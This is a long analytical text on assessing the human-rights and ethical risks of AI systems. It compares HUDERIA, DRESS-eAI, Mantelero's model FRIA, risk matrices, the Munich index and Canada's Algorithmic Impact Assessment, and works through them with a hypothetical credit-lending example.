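Risk assessors in other fields find possible harms by brainstorming, studying past cases, modelling failures and working through checklists. AI methods rely mainly on checklists, according to Mantelero, who thinks they are useful only if experts adapt them to the case. The choice of questions may be biased, and people tend to give answers that confirm what they already believe. A fixed list can also miss a lot in cases like video surveillance, where a camera's effect depends on whether it records all the time, recognises faces or shares its data, and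 on whether it is in a school, at a border or in a high-crime street.

In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted HUDERIA, a method for assessing how AI systems could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Assessors first examine where people will use the system, how its developers built it and how the organisation will deploy it. In a separate stakeholder process, they then work out whom the system could affect, consider what their own backgrounds might prevent them from seeing, and choose how to involve the people concerned. They use this work to assess the impacts in detail and plan how to mitigate them.

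The Alan Turing Institute drafted an earlier proposal for HUDERIA in 2021. Mantelero criticised it for grouping different rights together and for including questions about effects on democracy, where he thinks a benchmark is hard to define. He didn't object to its questions about context and affected groups, and he recommends starting from existing checklists of this kind.

Felländer and colleagues developed DRESS-eAI at the AI Sustainability Center, a Stockholm start-up. The method starts inside the organisation being assessed and has six phases, modelled on ISO 31000.

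1. **Define the use case.** The organisation describes the system and picks a team from several departments.
2. **Scan for weaknesses.** Staff in eight roles, from developers to human resources, answer more than 150 questions with "yes", "in progress", "not sure" or "no".
3. **Assess the risks.** Workshops turn the weaknesses into risk scenarios and rank them by likelihood and severity.
4. **Choose mitigations.** Each measure gets an owner.
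5. **Engage stakeholders.** The team collects their feedback and may change the mitigation plan.
6. **Review.** A second scan tracks whether the measures worked.

Felländer and colleagues applied the method to a system that predicts how far job seekers are from finding work. A neural network uses 64 pieces of information about each person, and rules then place the person in one of three categories. A case worker can change that placement. The initial concern was discrimination against groups such as foreign-born women. The assessment found nine scenarios that were both likely and severe. In response, the organisation changed the case workers' screens to prevent misuse, wrote statements of the system's purpose, added explanations of its results, and set up a permanent ethics group.

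These are sensible steps, and the scan seems to have found gaps that a purely technical review might have missed. But the case study gives no figures on how the system treated foreign-born women before or after. Felländer and colleagues also evaluated their own method without a comparison group, and they acknowledge that a process based on self-assessment surveys can appear effective when it isn't.

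A further weakness is that people outside the organisation comment in phase five, after the team has decided which harms to consider and what to do about them. A job seeker could object to a measure on the list, but adding a harm that nobody had thought of would mean reopening phase three. HUDERIA's order is better for finding harms because it identifies the affected people first.

Both methods still need someone to imagine what could happen. Assessors can do this by writing a scenario that follows one person through one use of the system. Suppose a care worker on short contracts applies for a car loan. The model treats her many employers as a sign of instability and rejects her application. She can't get to the early shift by bus, so she loses working hours, and she never learns what counted against her. This scenario gives an assessor a hard impact (lost wages), a soft one (no way to understand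 or contest the decision), an affected group, and a specific check (whether refusals rise with the number of past employers).

Some effects appear only when a system spreads, so following one person won't reveal them. To find these effects, Govers and colleagues used the Futures Wheel, in which a team writes the spread of the system in the middle of a page and adds three rings of consequences around it, each following from the last. For example, if most lenders bought the same model, a person refused once might be refused everywhere, and people might then avoid anything that could lower their score. They also used Empathy Mapping, in which a team notes what a person would see, hear, say, do, think and feel. Each team had to pick one person it could relate to and one it couldn't.

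### An experiment on AI help with brainstorming

Govers and colleagues tested whether an AI assistant helps teams do this work. They ran 15 workshops in the summer of 2025, with 82 people in small groups. They used the first five to design the assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They used the other ten, with 54 people, to compare teams that had the assistant with teams that didn't.

Six of the ten teams considered the companion chatbot, using the Futures Wheel, Empathy Mapping or a blank page. The other four considered a system for monitoring kidneys and allocating transplants, using only the two structured methods, which had done better than the blank page. That makes one team for each combination of system, method and condition. Each team listed benefits, risks and mitigations.

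| Ideas listed | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, no AI | Kidney system, with AI | Kidney system, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Mitigations | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

Teams with the AI assistant listed 48% more ideas for the chatbot. For the kidney system, the increase was 41% based on the paper's counts, although the figure in its text is 22%. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and mitigations. Only 16 of the 79 extra ideas about the chatbot were risks, as were only 4 of the 40 about the kidney system, so the assistant was less help in finding harms than the totals suggest.

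Outside raters then judged the ideas. Five people rated each idea, drawn from a pool of 90 who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI at least three times a week. They found the chatbot risks from AI-assisted teams more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) and more severe (3.56 against 3.30), but no more original. For the kidney system, they saw no clear difference in plausibility or severity, but rated the assisted teams' risks somewhat more specific to that system and their mitigations slightly more effective. Govers and colleagues conclude that AI helps most when a team knows enough to build on its suggestions. GPT-4.1 is well behind current models, so the weaker result for the kidney system may no longer hold.

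An early version of the assistant offered ideas unprompted every few minutes, and participants found it intrusive and "patronising". The final version gave hints only when asked. Teams mostly used it when they had run out of ideas or time, and fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from it. They liked how it grouped similar ideas and gave examples of real incidents, such as romance fraud involving relationship chatbots. One participant said that people became "less critical of what the tool said" when time was short. The risks that people thought of themselves were more often about society and the long term, while the assistant's were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. A team that relied on the assistant too early might therefore have missed many of the soft impacts.

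The study had only one team per combination, so a talented or talkative group could account for part of any difference. The raters judged only the ideas that teams wrote down, so they couldn't tell which harms a team had overlooked. Participants who had AI help with the chatbot felt less anxious about it afterwards and were more willing to recommend it to friends and family. Govers and colleagues suggest this is welcome, and it may reflect better mitigations, but an exercise meant to find harms could also be making people too comfortable with the product.

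### Who is usually missing

The workshop participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and their average age was 31. Govers and colleagues chose them to resemble the people who design AI products, which suited their research question, but people with this profile are not the most likely to be waiting for a kidney transplant.

The same gap appears across the field. Ayling and Chapman's *Putting AI ethics to work* examined who takes part when organisations use AI ethics tools. The people who apply the tools are mostly those who build and test the product, and managers read the results. Users, the wider public and vulnerable groups with little voice rarely take part. DRESS-eAI drew on a slightly broader group. Of the 18 organisations in the expert exercises used to develop it, two were human rights groups and none represented job seekers.

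EU law does little to change this. The European Parliament wanted most deployers to involve representatives of affected groups in the fundamental rights impact assessment and to give the bodies consulted six weeks to respond. The final AI Act says only in a recital that deployers "could involve" such representatives where appropriate. Mantelero thinks this departs from good practice in human rights assessment, where participation is normal.

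He also sees why a duty would be hard to write. An AI system can sort people into groups that had no name before, and the members may not know they belong to one. Women and ethnic minorities have organisations that can speak for them, but people who have had four employers in two years do not. The lender could partly solve this by using its own records to invite a sample of the people it refused, but it would still not hear from those who never applied because they expected a refusal.

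## Measuring likelihood and severity

After listing the possible harms, an assessor estimates how likely each one is and how severe it would be. Likelihood is hard to measure because the number depends on exactly what the assessor counts. Severity is even harder to measure because there is no agreed unit for ethical harms.

Suppose that in 1 of every 10,000 decisions, the lender's software confuses an applicant with another person who has the same name and date of birth, and the model refuses her because of that person's debts.

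### The same harm can be rare or almost certain

At 20,000 decisions a year, the lender should expect two mix-ups annually on average. The chance of a year without any is 0.9999 to the power of 20,000, or about 14%, so the chance of at least one is about 86%.

The figure changes again if the assessor looks at particular people. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 applicants have a namesake with the same date of birth. Only they can be confused with someone else, so both of the expected mix-ups will happen to them.

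| Event | Chance |
|---|---|
| A given decision involves a mix-up | 0.01% |
| A typical customer who applies ten times suffers at least one | 0.1% |
| An applicant with a namesake suffers one when she applies | 1% |
| The lender mixes up at least one applicant this year | 86% |

All four figures describe the same software. Gasiola and colleagues illustrate this with a weather forecast. A 40% chance of rain may mean that it rained on 40% of similar days in the past, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day. On the second reading, you will almost certainly get wet if you stay out. They add that a single social media post may barely affect a user's mental health, while thousands together may do real damage.

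Which event to measure depends on what the figure is for. The rate per decision is best for judging the software. The yearly chance of at least one mix-up mostly reflects the lender's size. A lender with 200,000 applications a year would still have a 98% chance even if its software made mix-ups a fifth as often per application. The number of people harmed each year is a better measure of what the lender is responsible for.

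The 86% also holds only if mix-ups happen independently. If they came in batches of 20, each caused by a faulty data import, the same average of two a year would mean about one batch every ten years. The chance of any mix-up in a given year would then be only about 10%, but a year with a faulty import would bring 20 of them.

Gasiola and colleagues worry about "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation makes its system look safest. The AI Act leaves companies room to do this, because providers and deployers carry out much of the assessment themselves. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations. This takes little work, since anyone who knows the rate and the number of applicants can fill in most of the table above in a few minutes.

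### A clean test doesn't mean a rate of zero

In practice, the lender has to estimate the rate of mix-ups. Suppose it checks 500 randomly chosen decisions and finds no mix-ups. If the true rate were 0.6%, a sample of 500 would still contain none about 5% of the time. Statisticians call 0.6% the 95% upper bound, because the sample can't rule out lower rates with 95% confidence. At 20,000 applications a year, a 0.6% rate would mean 120 mix-ups.

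A quick way to get this bound is to divide 3 by the number of clean cases. The lender would therefore need about 30,000 clean cases, or a year and a half of applications, to support a claim of 1 in 10,000.

The same clean test can support very different estimates:

| How the assessor reads 500 clean cases | Rate | Mix-ups a year |
|---|---|---|
| The observed frequency is the probability | 0% | 0 |
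| All rates were equally plausible before the test (a Bayesian average) | 0.2% | 40 |
| The 95% upper bound | 0.6% | 120 |

Gasiola and colleagues attribute the first reading to frequentists, who define probability by how often something happens. This is a little unfair, because the upper bound is also a frequentist tool. Their main point is that if no observed harm counts as no risk, a company benefits from collecting little data. With the upper bound, a company benefits from testing more, since 5,000 cases without a mix-up would lower the bound to 0.06%, or 12 mix-ups a year. The drawback is that a small company's harmless system may look risky only because the company couldn't afford a large test.

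Even the upper bound holds only if the testers recognise the harm. If they notice only half of all mix-ups, the bound doubles to 1.2%, or 240 a year. This is a serious problem for soft impacts such as lost autonomy, which testers may not notice at all.

The choice of sample also matters. A random 500 applicants would include about five with a namesake, and finding no mix-ups among those five would still be consistent with a rate as high as 45% in that group. The lender would learn far more by checking 200 applicants with namesakes. If it found no mix-ups among them, the upper bound on the group's rate would be 1.5%, or three mix-ups a year.

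This kind of testing cannot measure some harms. Gasiola and colleagues mention events that have never happened and harms that appear far downstream, such as the effect of a CV-scoring tool on society. An assessor can still give these a probability but should record it as a judgement.

### Severity has no natural unit

After a mix-up, one applicant may spend an afternoon on the phone and another may lose her job, and both may feel humiliated at being treated as bad debtors. The lender can count the hours and euros lost, but it has no common unit for comparing either with humiliation. It also rarely learns what happened to people after it refused them.

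Money is the usual candidate for a common unit because people understand it and the lender can compare it with the cost of prevention. Besides the €400 award for the unlawful data transfer, Gasiola and colleagues mention damages for violations of the rights to life and physical integrity. But they also report that the Commission, in its impact assessment for the AI Act, concluded that effects on fundamental rights couldn't be quantified, at least not in money. Putting a price on harm makes some sense for the right to property but very little for freedom of expression or the rule of law.

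The amount of money lost can be a poor measure of severity, even when the harm is financial. Suppose one applicant loses a €3,000 contract but has savings, while another loses €900 in wages and can't pay her rent. A lender that ranks harms in euros would rank the first applicant's loss as more severe, and would tend to protect its better-off customers first.

Assessors must also decide whose view of the harm counts. Gasiola and colleagues point out that property may be worth more to its owner than to the market, and that courts sometimes take perceived harm into account. Assessors who ignored perception would miss fear and humiliation, which are real harms, but they can't rely on perception alone. An applicant who never learns about the mix-up doesn't feel wronged, and someone used to bad treatment may not complain. Gasiola and colleagues cite legal scholars who want assessors to consider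 people's perceptions together with objective measures and actual consequences. That seems right, although assessors must still decide what to do when these disagree.

Most methods avoid the problem of units by using an ordinal scale. An assessor can say that losing a job is worse than losing an afternoon without saying how many afternoons equal a job. Gasiola and colleagues think court decisions could help build such a scale. If courts rank interference A above B in one case and B above C in another, an assessor can start to put all three in order. But courts balance rights in specific circumstances, so a ranking from one case may not hold in the next.

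### Mantelero's four variables

Alessandro Mantelero, a professor at the Politecnico di Torino, splits each half of risk in two. Likelihood combines the probability of harm with exposure, and severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to overcome it. He and a Catalan working group tried the method on real systems in Mantelero, Guzmán and colleagues (2025), *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)*. The scales, slightly reworded, are these:

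| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Harm is improbable | Few of the people identified could be affected | Minor | Little, such as lost time or irritation |
| Medium | Harm may occur | Some could be | Significant | Some difficulty, such as extra costs, fear or stress |
| High | Harm is probable | Most could be | Serious | Serious difficulty, such as economic loss or worse health |
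| Very high | Harm is highly probable | Almost all could be | Serious or even irreversible | Nobody can overcome it, as with lasting illness or death |

Mantelero and colleagues chose four levels because a scale with no midpoint makes it harder to settle on "average". Assessors estimate probability from similar past cases and from scenarios or simulations. For gravity, they rely more on the law, including how courts have treated comparable violations. The working group considers the assessment a job for experts and found that experienced people could complete a first round in two or three meetings of three hours each.

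The assessor then combines the ratings in a grid. This is the one for likelihood, with L, M, H and VH for the four levels:

| | Probability low | Probability medium | Probability high | Probability very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exposure low** | L | L/M | L/H | L/VH |
| **Exposure medium** | M/L | M | M/H | M/VH |
| **Exposure high** | H/L | H/M | H | H/VH |
| **Exposure very high** | VH/L | VH/M | VH/H | VH |

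When both ratings agree, the result is obvious. The other cells contain a pair of letters, and their colour gives the resulting level. A second grid of the same design combines gravity and effort into severity, and a third combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on one right.

Slides by Mantelero (2022) about an AI toy show how some unequal ratings combine. He rated the risk that someone might use the toy to harass a child. The probability was medium because the toy was easy to access, although few people would want to attack it. Exposure was low because children mostly used the toy in safe places. Medium probability and low exposure gave a low likelihood. Gravity and effort were both medium, so severity was medium. Low likelihood and medium severity gave a medium overall impact.

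So a low and a medium rating combined to give low in the first grid and medium in the last. Rounding up in the last grid is cautious, but rounding down in the first had already removed a level. Both choices may be reasonable, but they are value judgements that whoever colours the grid makes before anyone looks at a particular system.

The scales have two other weak points. An irreversible harm raises the scores for both gravity and effort, so it counts twice. Phrases such as "may occur" have no numbers attached, so one team might use them for a 5% chance and another for 50%. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, Mantelero called the formulation "descriptive rather than mathematical" and said this was typical of fundamental rights work. That is a fair defence for gravity, where numbers would be falsely precise, but it is less convincing for probability and exposure,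 where the lender often has data.

### The Catalan tool and the Commission note

APDCAT turned the model into free desktop software in October 2026. As Rijo explains in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (2026), the user describes the system, selects the affected rights and gives each one four ratings. The software then produces a score on four levels. After the user adds safeguards, it recalculates the residual risk and exports a report. APDCAT warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters. DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a form for organisations that also have to assess data protection, places the same tables after the data protection questions.

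Mantelero also wrote *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a May 2026 note for the Commission's research ethics team. It is for researchers who apply for EU funding and the experts who review their proposals. Researchers rate each right from low to very high on the same four variables and don't convert the levels into numbers or average them across rights, according to Rijo's *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (2026).

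Neither document binds the lender. The note carries a disclaimer that it isn't official EU guidance, and the European Commission is still collecting feedback on its own draft FRIA questionnaire. But a lender that must produce an assessment by December 2027 may well use an existing tool.

### Rating the lender's mix-ups

The mix-ups affect the right to the protection of personal data. Suppose the lender rates gravity as medium because a wrongful refusal is a significant harm. It also rates effort as medium because the applicant has to spend money and endure some stress to correct her file. Severity is therefore medium. To rate likelihood, the team still has to choose an event and decide which people to count.

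| | First reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A mix-up in a given decision | At least one mix-up this year |
| People counted | All 20,000 applicants | The 200 with a namesake |
| Probability | Low (0.01%) | Very high (86%) |
| Exposure | Low (1% could be affected) | Very high (all could be) |
| Likelihood | Low | Very high |
| Severity | Medium | Medium |
| Overall impact | Medium | High |

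The overall impacts combine likelihood and severity in the same way as the toy assessment, where Mantelero rated the impact on privacy as high because its likelihood was very high and its severity was medium. The lender's software is identical in both columns.

The first reading is closer to the model's wording, in which exposure concerns the people on whom the organisation may use the system. But it disadvantages minorities, because the smaller the group a fault can harm, the lower the exposure, even if the fault harms everyone in that group. The second reading avoids this but exaggerates the risk, because an applicant with a namesake has only a 1% chance of a mix-up each time she applies. The lender should write the event and the group next to each rating, so that readers can see which choice produced the level.

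The choice between rating likelihood per decision and per year also affects whether safeguards appear to work. Suppose the lender starts matching addresses as well, and this prevents nine out of ten mix-ups. The chance of at least one a year falls from 86% to 18%, so the yearly rating should improve. The rating per decision was already low and stays low, so a team using it would see no benefit from the change.

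### Moral intensity

Wernaart has proposed judging ethical issues by their moral intensity, measured on six dimensions. The management scholar Thomas Jones introduced the idea to business ethics in 1991 to explain why people take some moral issues more seriously than others.

| Dimension | What it covers | Closest of Mantelero's variables |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of consequences | The total harm to all victims | Gravity and exposure |
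| Probability of effect | How likely the act is to happen and cause harm | Probability |
| Concentration of effect | How few people bear a given total of harm | None |
| Temporal immediacy | How soon the harm would follow | None |
| Social consensus | How widely people agree that the act is wrong | None |
| Proximity | How close the decision-maker feels to the victims | None |

It is also useful to measure how concentrated the harm is. If the lender's errors cost applicants €100,000 in total, it matters whether 10,000 people lose €10 each or ten people lose €10,000 each. Mantelero's exposure rating would be higher in the first case, although most people would find the second worse. His gravity rating should correct for this, but only if the assessor considers the loss to each person.

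The last three dimensions are better at explaining how people react to harm than at measuring it. A harm that arrives in five years leaves more time for prevention but is no milder for the person who suffers it. Social consensus would give new harms low scores because the public hasn't yet formed an opinion about them. Proximity is the most doubtful dimension. Managers may feel little connection with people on short contracts, and a method that counted this would treat those people's losses as smaller. An assessor could use proximity as a warning, because if nobody on the team knows anyone like the people affected, the team is probably underrating the harm.

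Moral intensity also has no separate component for the effort needed to remedy a harm. This gap matters for the lender, because a refusal that an applicant can overturn in a day is much less serious than one that stays on her record for years.

### Spreading severity over several levels

Mantelero's scales require one level for each variable, but the same mix-up can be trivial for one applicant and disastrous for another. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) let respondents express this kind of uncertainty. They ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's ratings and reasons. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over the next five years. For each risk, they spread their probability over five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic,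 so they didn't have to pick just one.

An average severity rating can hide differences in the chance of catastrophic harm. Dangerous AI capabilities and competition between developers had the same average severity, 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave the first a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm and the second 16.6%. The uncertainty ranges around these two percentages overlap, so the difference may not mean much.

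Each level of Saeri and colleagues' scale covers several kinds of harm. "Catastrophic", for instance, means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something like the global collapse of democracy. The researchers acknowledge that these may not be equally bad, and that experts may have focused on whichever kind was easiest to quantify. They also describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

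The published figures are averages across the panel, so they don't separate each expert's own uncertainty from disagreement between experts. The average would be 20% if every expert gave a catastrophe a 20% chance, or if one expert in five were certain of a catastrophe and the rest were certain there would be none. Readers need the individual answers to tell these cases apart, and Saeri and colleagues have published their data.

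A lender can also assign a probability to each severity level, though it would have no use for a level that starts at a million deaths. Suppose its team gives the severity of a mix-up a 10% chance of being low, 60% medium, 20% high and 10% very high. A single rating of "medium" would leave out the 30% chance of something worse. With the full spread, the team can also see a reason to look for what separates the worst cases from the rest. If some applicants need the car to keep their job, for example, the lender can ask about this on the application form and have a person check those refusals first.

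## From scores to a risk level and its consequences

Once the lender has estimated how likely and how severe each harm is, it has to decide which harms to deal with first. A regulator overseeing thousands of systems has to decide which ones need strict rules. Both usually combine likelihood and severity into one risk level and attach duties to that level. They can combine the two scores in several ways, and the choice of method alone can change a system's rating from low to high risk.

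### Expected risk and screening

The textbook method is expected risk. The assessor multiplies the probability of each possible harm by its severity and adds up the results. Gasiola and colleagues give this formula, in which E is one possible harm, P(E) its probability and s(E) its severity:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

The result is an average. If a model has a 1% chance per application of causing a harm worth 50 points, and can cause no other harm, its expected risk is half a point on each one. Over the lender's 20,000 applications a year, that adds up to about 10,000 points.

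Gasiola and colleagues also describe two kinds of screening, which prioritize either severity or probability. In severity-first screening, the regulator sets a cut-off for severity and estimates probability only for the systems above it. This saves effort, because probability often takes a lot of work to estimate. Probability-first screening reverses the order.

Suppose a regulator applies all three methods to three invented systems. Suppose also, unrealistically, that it can measure severity in points, with one point for a wasted afternoon. It uses these rules:

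- **Expected risk:** a system is high-risk above 0.1 points per application.
- **Severity-first:** a system is high-risk if its harm is worth at least 20 points, unless the chance is below one in a million.
- **Probability-first:** a system is high-risk if the chance of harm is at least 5%, unless the harm is worth less than half a point.

| System and harm | Chance per application | Severity | Expected risk | Severity-first | Probability-first |
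|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A form checker demands documents that the applicant already sent | 20% | 1 | 0.2: high | Low | High |
| A scoring model refuses someone who would have repaid | 1% | 50 | 0.5: high | High | Low |
| A letter generator sends a woman's new address to a violent former partner | 1 in 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.05: low | High | Low |

Lowering the limit for expected risk wouldn't solve the problem of the letter generator. Any limit low enough to catch it would also catch the form checker, which would still rank as the greater risk. Gasiola and colleagues call this the "blind spot" of expected risk. The form checker ranks higher because it causes 4,000 points of harm a year, while the letter generator causes only 1,000 on average. Defending that ranking means assuming that enough wasted afternoons can outweigh an attack on one person, and the formula can't show whether that trade-off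 is right.

Gasiola and colleagues stress that the order of screening matters. It matters in this example because each screening rule has a demanding first cut-off and a lenient second one. If the regulator instead required at least 20 points and at least a 5% chance, the same systems would pass in either order, and the order would affect only the amount of work.

### Why the AI Act may put severity first

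Gasiola and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act follows the severity-first pattern. Their best evidence is Article 5, which lists banned practices. For example, it bans the police from using real-time facial recognition and similar remote identification in public spaces, with some exceptions. The ban doesn't depend on how often the technology harms someone. Under a pure expected-risk rule, a developer could defend even a very severe interference with people's rights by showing that it was unlikely enough.

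Some of the bans mention likelihood. For example, a system that exploits people's vulnerabilities is banned only if it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Gasiola and colleagues read this as a second test that applies after the legislator has decided that the practice is severe enough to consider banning. They read the high-risk list in Annex III, which includes credit scoring, the same way. The list covers uses with severe effects on people, and Article 6(3) then lets a provider argue that its system poses no significant risk.

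This reading fits the bans well, but it fits Article 6(3) less well because the conditions there mostly concern the system's part in a decision, such as whether it performs only a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for a human assessment or improves work a person has already completed. Such a system may well be less likely to cause harm, but the provider doesn't have to calculate a probability. The exemptions are also narrow. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's guidelines don't let a provider avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. The lender therefore can't avoid its duties by having an employee click "confirm" on every refusal.

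The severity-first reading also does not show how legislators chose what to put on the lists, which came out of political negotiation. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) object that the Act sorts systems by broad areas of application. They propose assessing the risk in a concrete situation by building realistic scenarios for each system, using a framework from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

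Under the severity-first approach, the lender's model is high-risk because it scores people for credit, however few mistakes it makes. This is hard on a careful lender, which gets the same classification as a careless one, but it prevents lenders from avoiding the rules with optimistic estimates of their own error rates.

### Risk matrices and the trouble with multiplying ranks

Most organisations don't measure severity in points, so they use a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood ranks on one side, severity ranks on the other, and a risk level in each cell. Mantelero's colour grids are examples. Many organisations fill in the cells by multiplying the two ranks, which can give the wrong risk level even in a very small example.

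Suppose an assessor scores harms by multiplying likelihood by severity. Harm X, with a likelihood of 3 and a severity of 2, scores 6. Harm Y, with a likelihood of 1 and a severity of 4, scores 4. But the severity ranks show only that a 4 is worse than a 3, not how much worse. If the harm doubles with each step, the assessor could just as well label the four ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. X would still score 6, but Y would now score 8 and rank above X, although neither harm has changed.

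Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that values on an ordinal scale can be ordered but not used in arithmetic. He points out that people multiply ranks such as "high" and "moderate" once the ranks have numbers, though nobody would multiply the words themselves. He lists several codings for the same five ranks, including 1 to 5 and 1, 2, 4, 8, 16.

If one harm ranks at least as high as another on both scales, and higher on one, it stays ahead whatever numbers the assessor chooses. But when one harm is more likely and the other more severe, the choice of numbers can decide which comes first. On a four-by-four grid, 36 of the 120 possible pairs of cells are of this second kind.

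The AI Ethics Impact Group rejected multiplication for a related reason. It argued that multiplying damage by probability would equate leaving home without an umbrella before a storm with the risk of a nuclear accident. This example is a weak objection to expected risk, because with realistic quantities the two products would be far apart. It is a much stronger objection to multiplying ranks. On two five-point scales, the umbrella case scores 5 for probability and 1 for damage, while the nuclear accident scores 1 for probability and 5 for damage, so both products are 5.

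A risk matrix can mislead even if nobody multiplies the scores. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Krisper repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks, which uses a matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both get the top frequency rating, so the leak with the larger single spill gets the higher risk level. But the other leak releases 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

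Cox's most serious finding is that a matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the more frequent harms are the less severe ones. A four-cell matrix is enough to show how. Suppose the lender rates a likelihood as high if it is above 50%, and a severity as high if it is above 50 points out of 100. A harm is a medium risk if one rating is high, and a low risk if neither is.

| | Likelihood | Severity | Matrix level | Expected risk |
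|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm P | 65% (high) | 10 (low) | Medium | 6.5 |
| Harm Q | 40% (low) | 35 (low) | Low | 14 |

In both rows, the likelihood and the severity add up to 75. If all the lender's harms followed that pattern, every medium risk would have a lower expected risk than every low one, and the lender would rank its risks better by reversing the matrix's ratings. Real harms won't fit this pattern exactly, but ethical harms often tend that way, with minor harms being common and severe ones rare.

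Practitioners such as Talbot (2018) still defend the matrix. In his reply to Cox's criticisms, Talbot accepts that matrices have many limitations and can mislead when the people using them are inexperienced or biased. But he finds that they keep a workshop focused and provoke good discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating. Krisper would replace them with fully quantitative methods, in which assessors estimate a range for each quantity and simulate the possible losses. That suits fuel leaks, but assessors can't estimate a range for humiliation without a unit to measure it in.

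For ethical harms, the best approach seems to be a compromise in which the lender states likelihood as a number with a range, describes severity in words, and has someone decide the risk level of each combination individually instead of multiplying. Mantelero's grids come close to this, but they express likelihood in words. The cells still contain value judgements, but these are visible to everyone and can't be mistaken for the result of a calculation.

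### The Munich index

In *On a Risk-Based Assessment Approach to AI Ethics Governance* (2022), Lütge, Hohma and colleagues at the Institute for Ethics in AI in Munich proposed a scheme that adds ratings together and is intended for every kind of AI system. The scheme divides each of the EU expert group's seven requirements into subcategories and gives every subcategory a score called the Reaction Urgency Index.

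The assessor starts with a qualitative overview. An existing checklist such as ALTAI is enough for this step. The assessor then rates six factors on a scale such as low to high. Most of these factors are adapted from Wernaart's dimensions of moral intensity. Magnitude, probability and prevalence (how widespread the consequences are) make up the risk intensity. Temporal immediacy, proximity (here, how strongly the provider perceives the consequences) and social discourse (how important a reaction is to society) make up the reaction demand.

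The index is the sum of all six. A heat map then shows the subcategories in blue, with darker shades for more urgent risks. The two sums also determine whether the whole system is categorized as low, medium or high stakes. Lütge and colleagues suggest possible consequences for each category. At low stakes, the provider might reassess the system regularly and report on it. Medium stakes might call for participatory design or regular monitoring by authorities. High stakes might call for monitoring by authorities or countermeasures that authorities help define.

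In the worked example, an expert workshop assessed the technical robustness and safety of self-driving cars. It rated the risk intensity high because a complex system can fail in many ways and cause serious accidents. It also rated the reaction demand high because the public would react strongly. The index is therefore high. This is plausible, but the example has no numbers and both ratings are high, so it doesn't test the method for combining them.

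As a harder test, suppose the lender's scoring model wrongly refuses people on short contracts, and its website chatbot has occasionally been rude to customers. The lender rates everything from 1 to 3.

| | Wrongful refusals | Rude chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 2 | 1 |
| Magnitude | 3 | 1 |
| Probability | 2 | 1 |
| **Risk intensity** | **7** | **3** |
| Proximity | 1 | 3 |
| Social discourse | 1 | 3 |
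| Temporal immediacy | 2 | 3 |
| **Reaction demand** | **4** | **9** |
| **Index** | **11** | **12** |

The chatbot ranks as more urgent because the managers have seen the screenshots and newspapers have written about them. If the lender counted risk intensity double, the refusals would score 18 and the chatbot 15. Lütge and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't settled how to weight the two dimensions and the ratings within them, whether one dimension can offset the other, or where to set the thresholds between low, medium and high stakes. They describe the tool as a blueprint, and had not yet written the questionnaire items or tested them in practice.

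The reaction demand is a reasonable guide to scheduling, since a company has reason to consider public concern and timing when it plans the next month's work. But it is a poor basis for deciding which systems the authorities monitor, because a harm that nobody has noticed would then get less oversight. A simple fix would be to set the category by risk intensity alone and use the reaction demand only to order the work within each category.

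### Canada's points and levels

Canada uses a scheme that settles most of what the Munich proposal left open. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that federal departments must complete when they automate administrative decisions about people. The May 2026 version has 65 risk questions worth a maximum of 169 points in total.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
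|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as consultation, data quality checks, audit trails and ways to appeal, for up to 77 points. A department deducts 15% from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of those points. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four impact levels applies.

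The level determines the department's duties. The table lists the main duties from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Secretariat has amended the directive since then, but peer review and human involvement still increase with the level.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
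| Typical impact | Little or none, brief and reversible | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Very high, permanent and irreversible |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and published documentation | Notice and published documentation |
| Who decides | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A human makes the final decision | A human makes the final decision |
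| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

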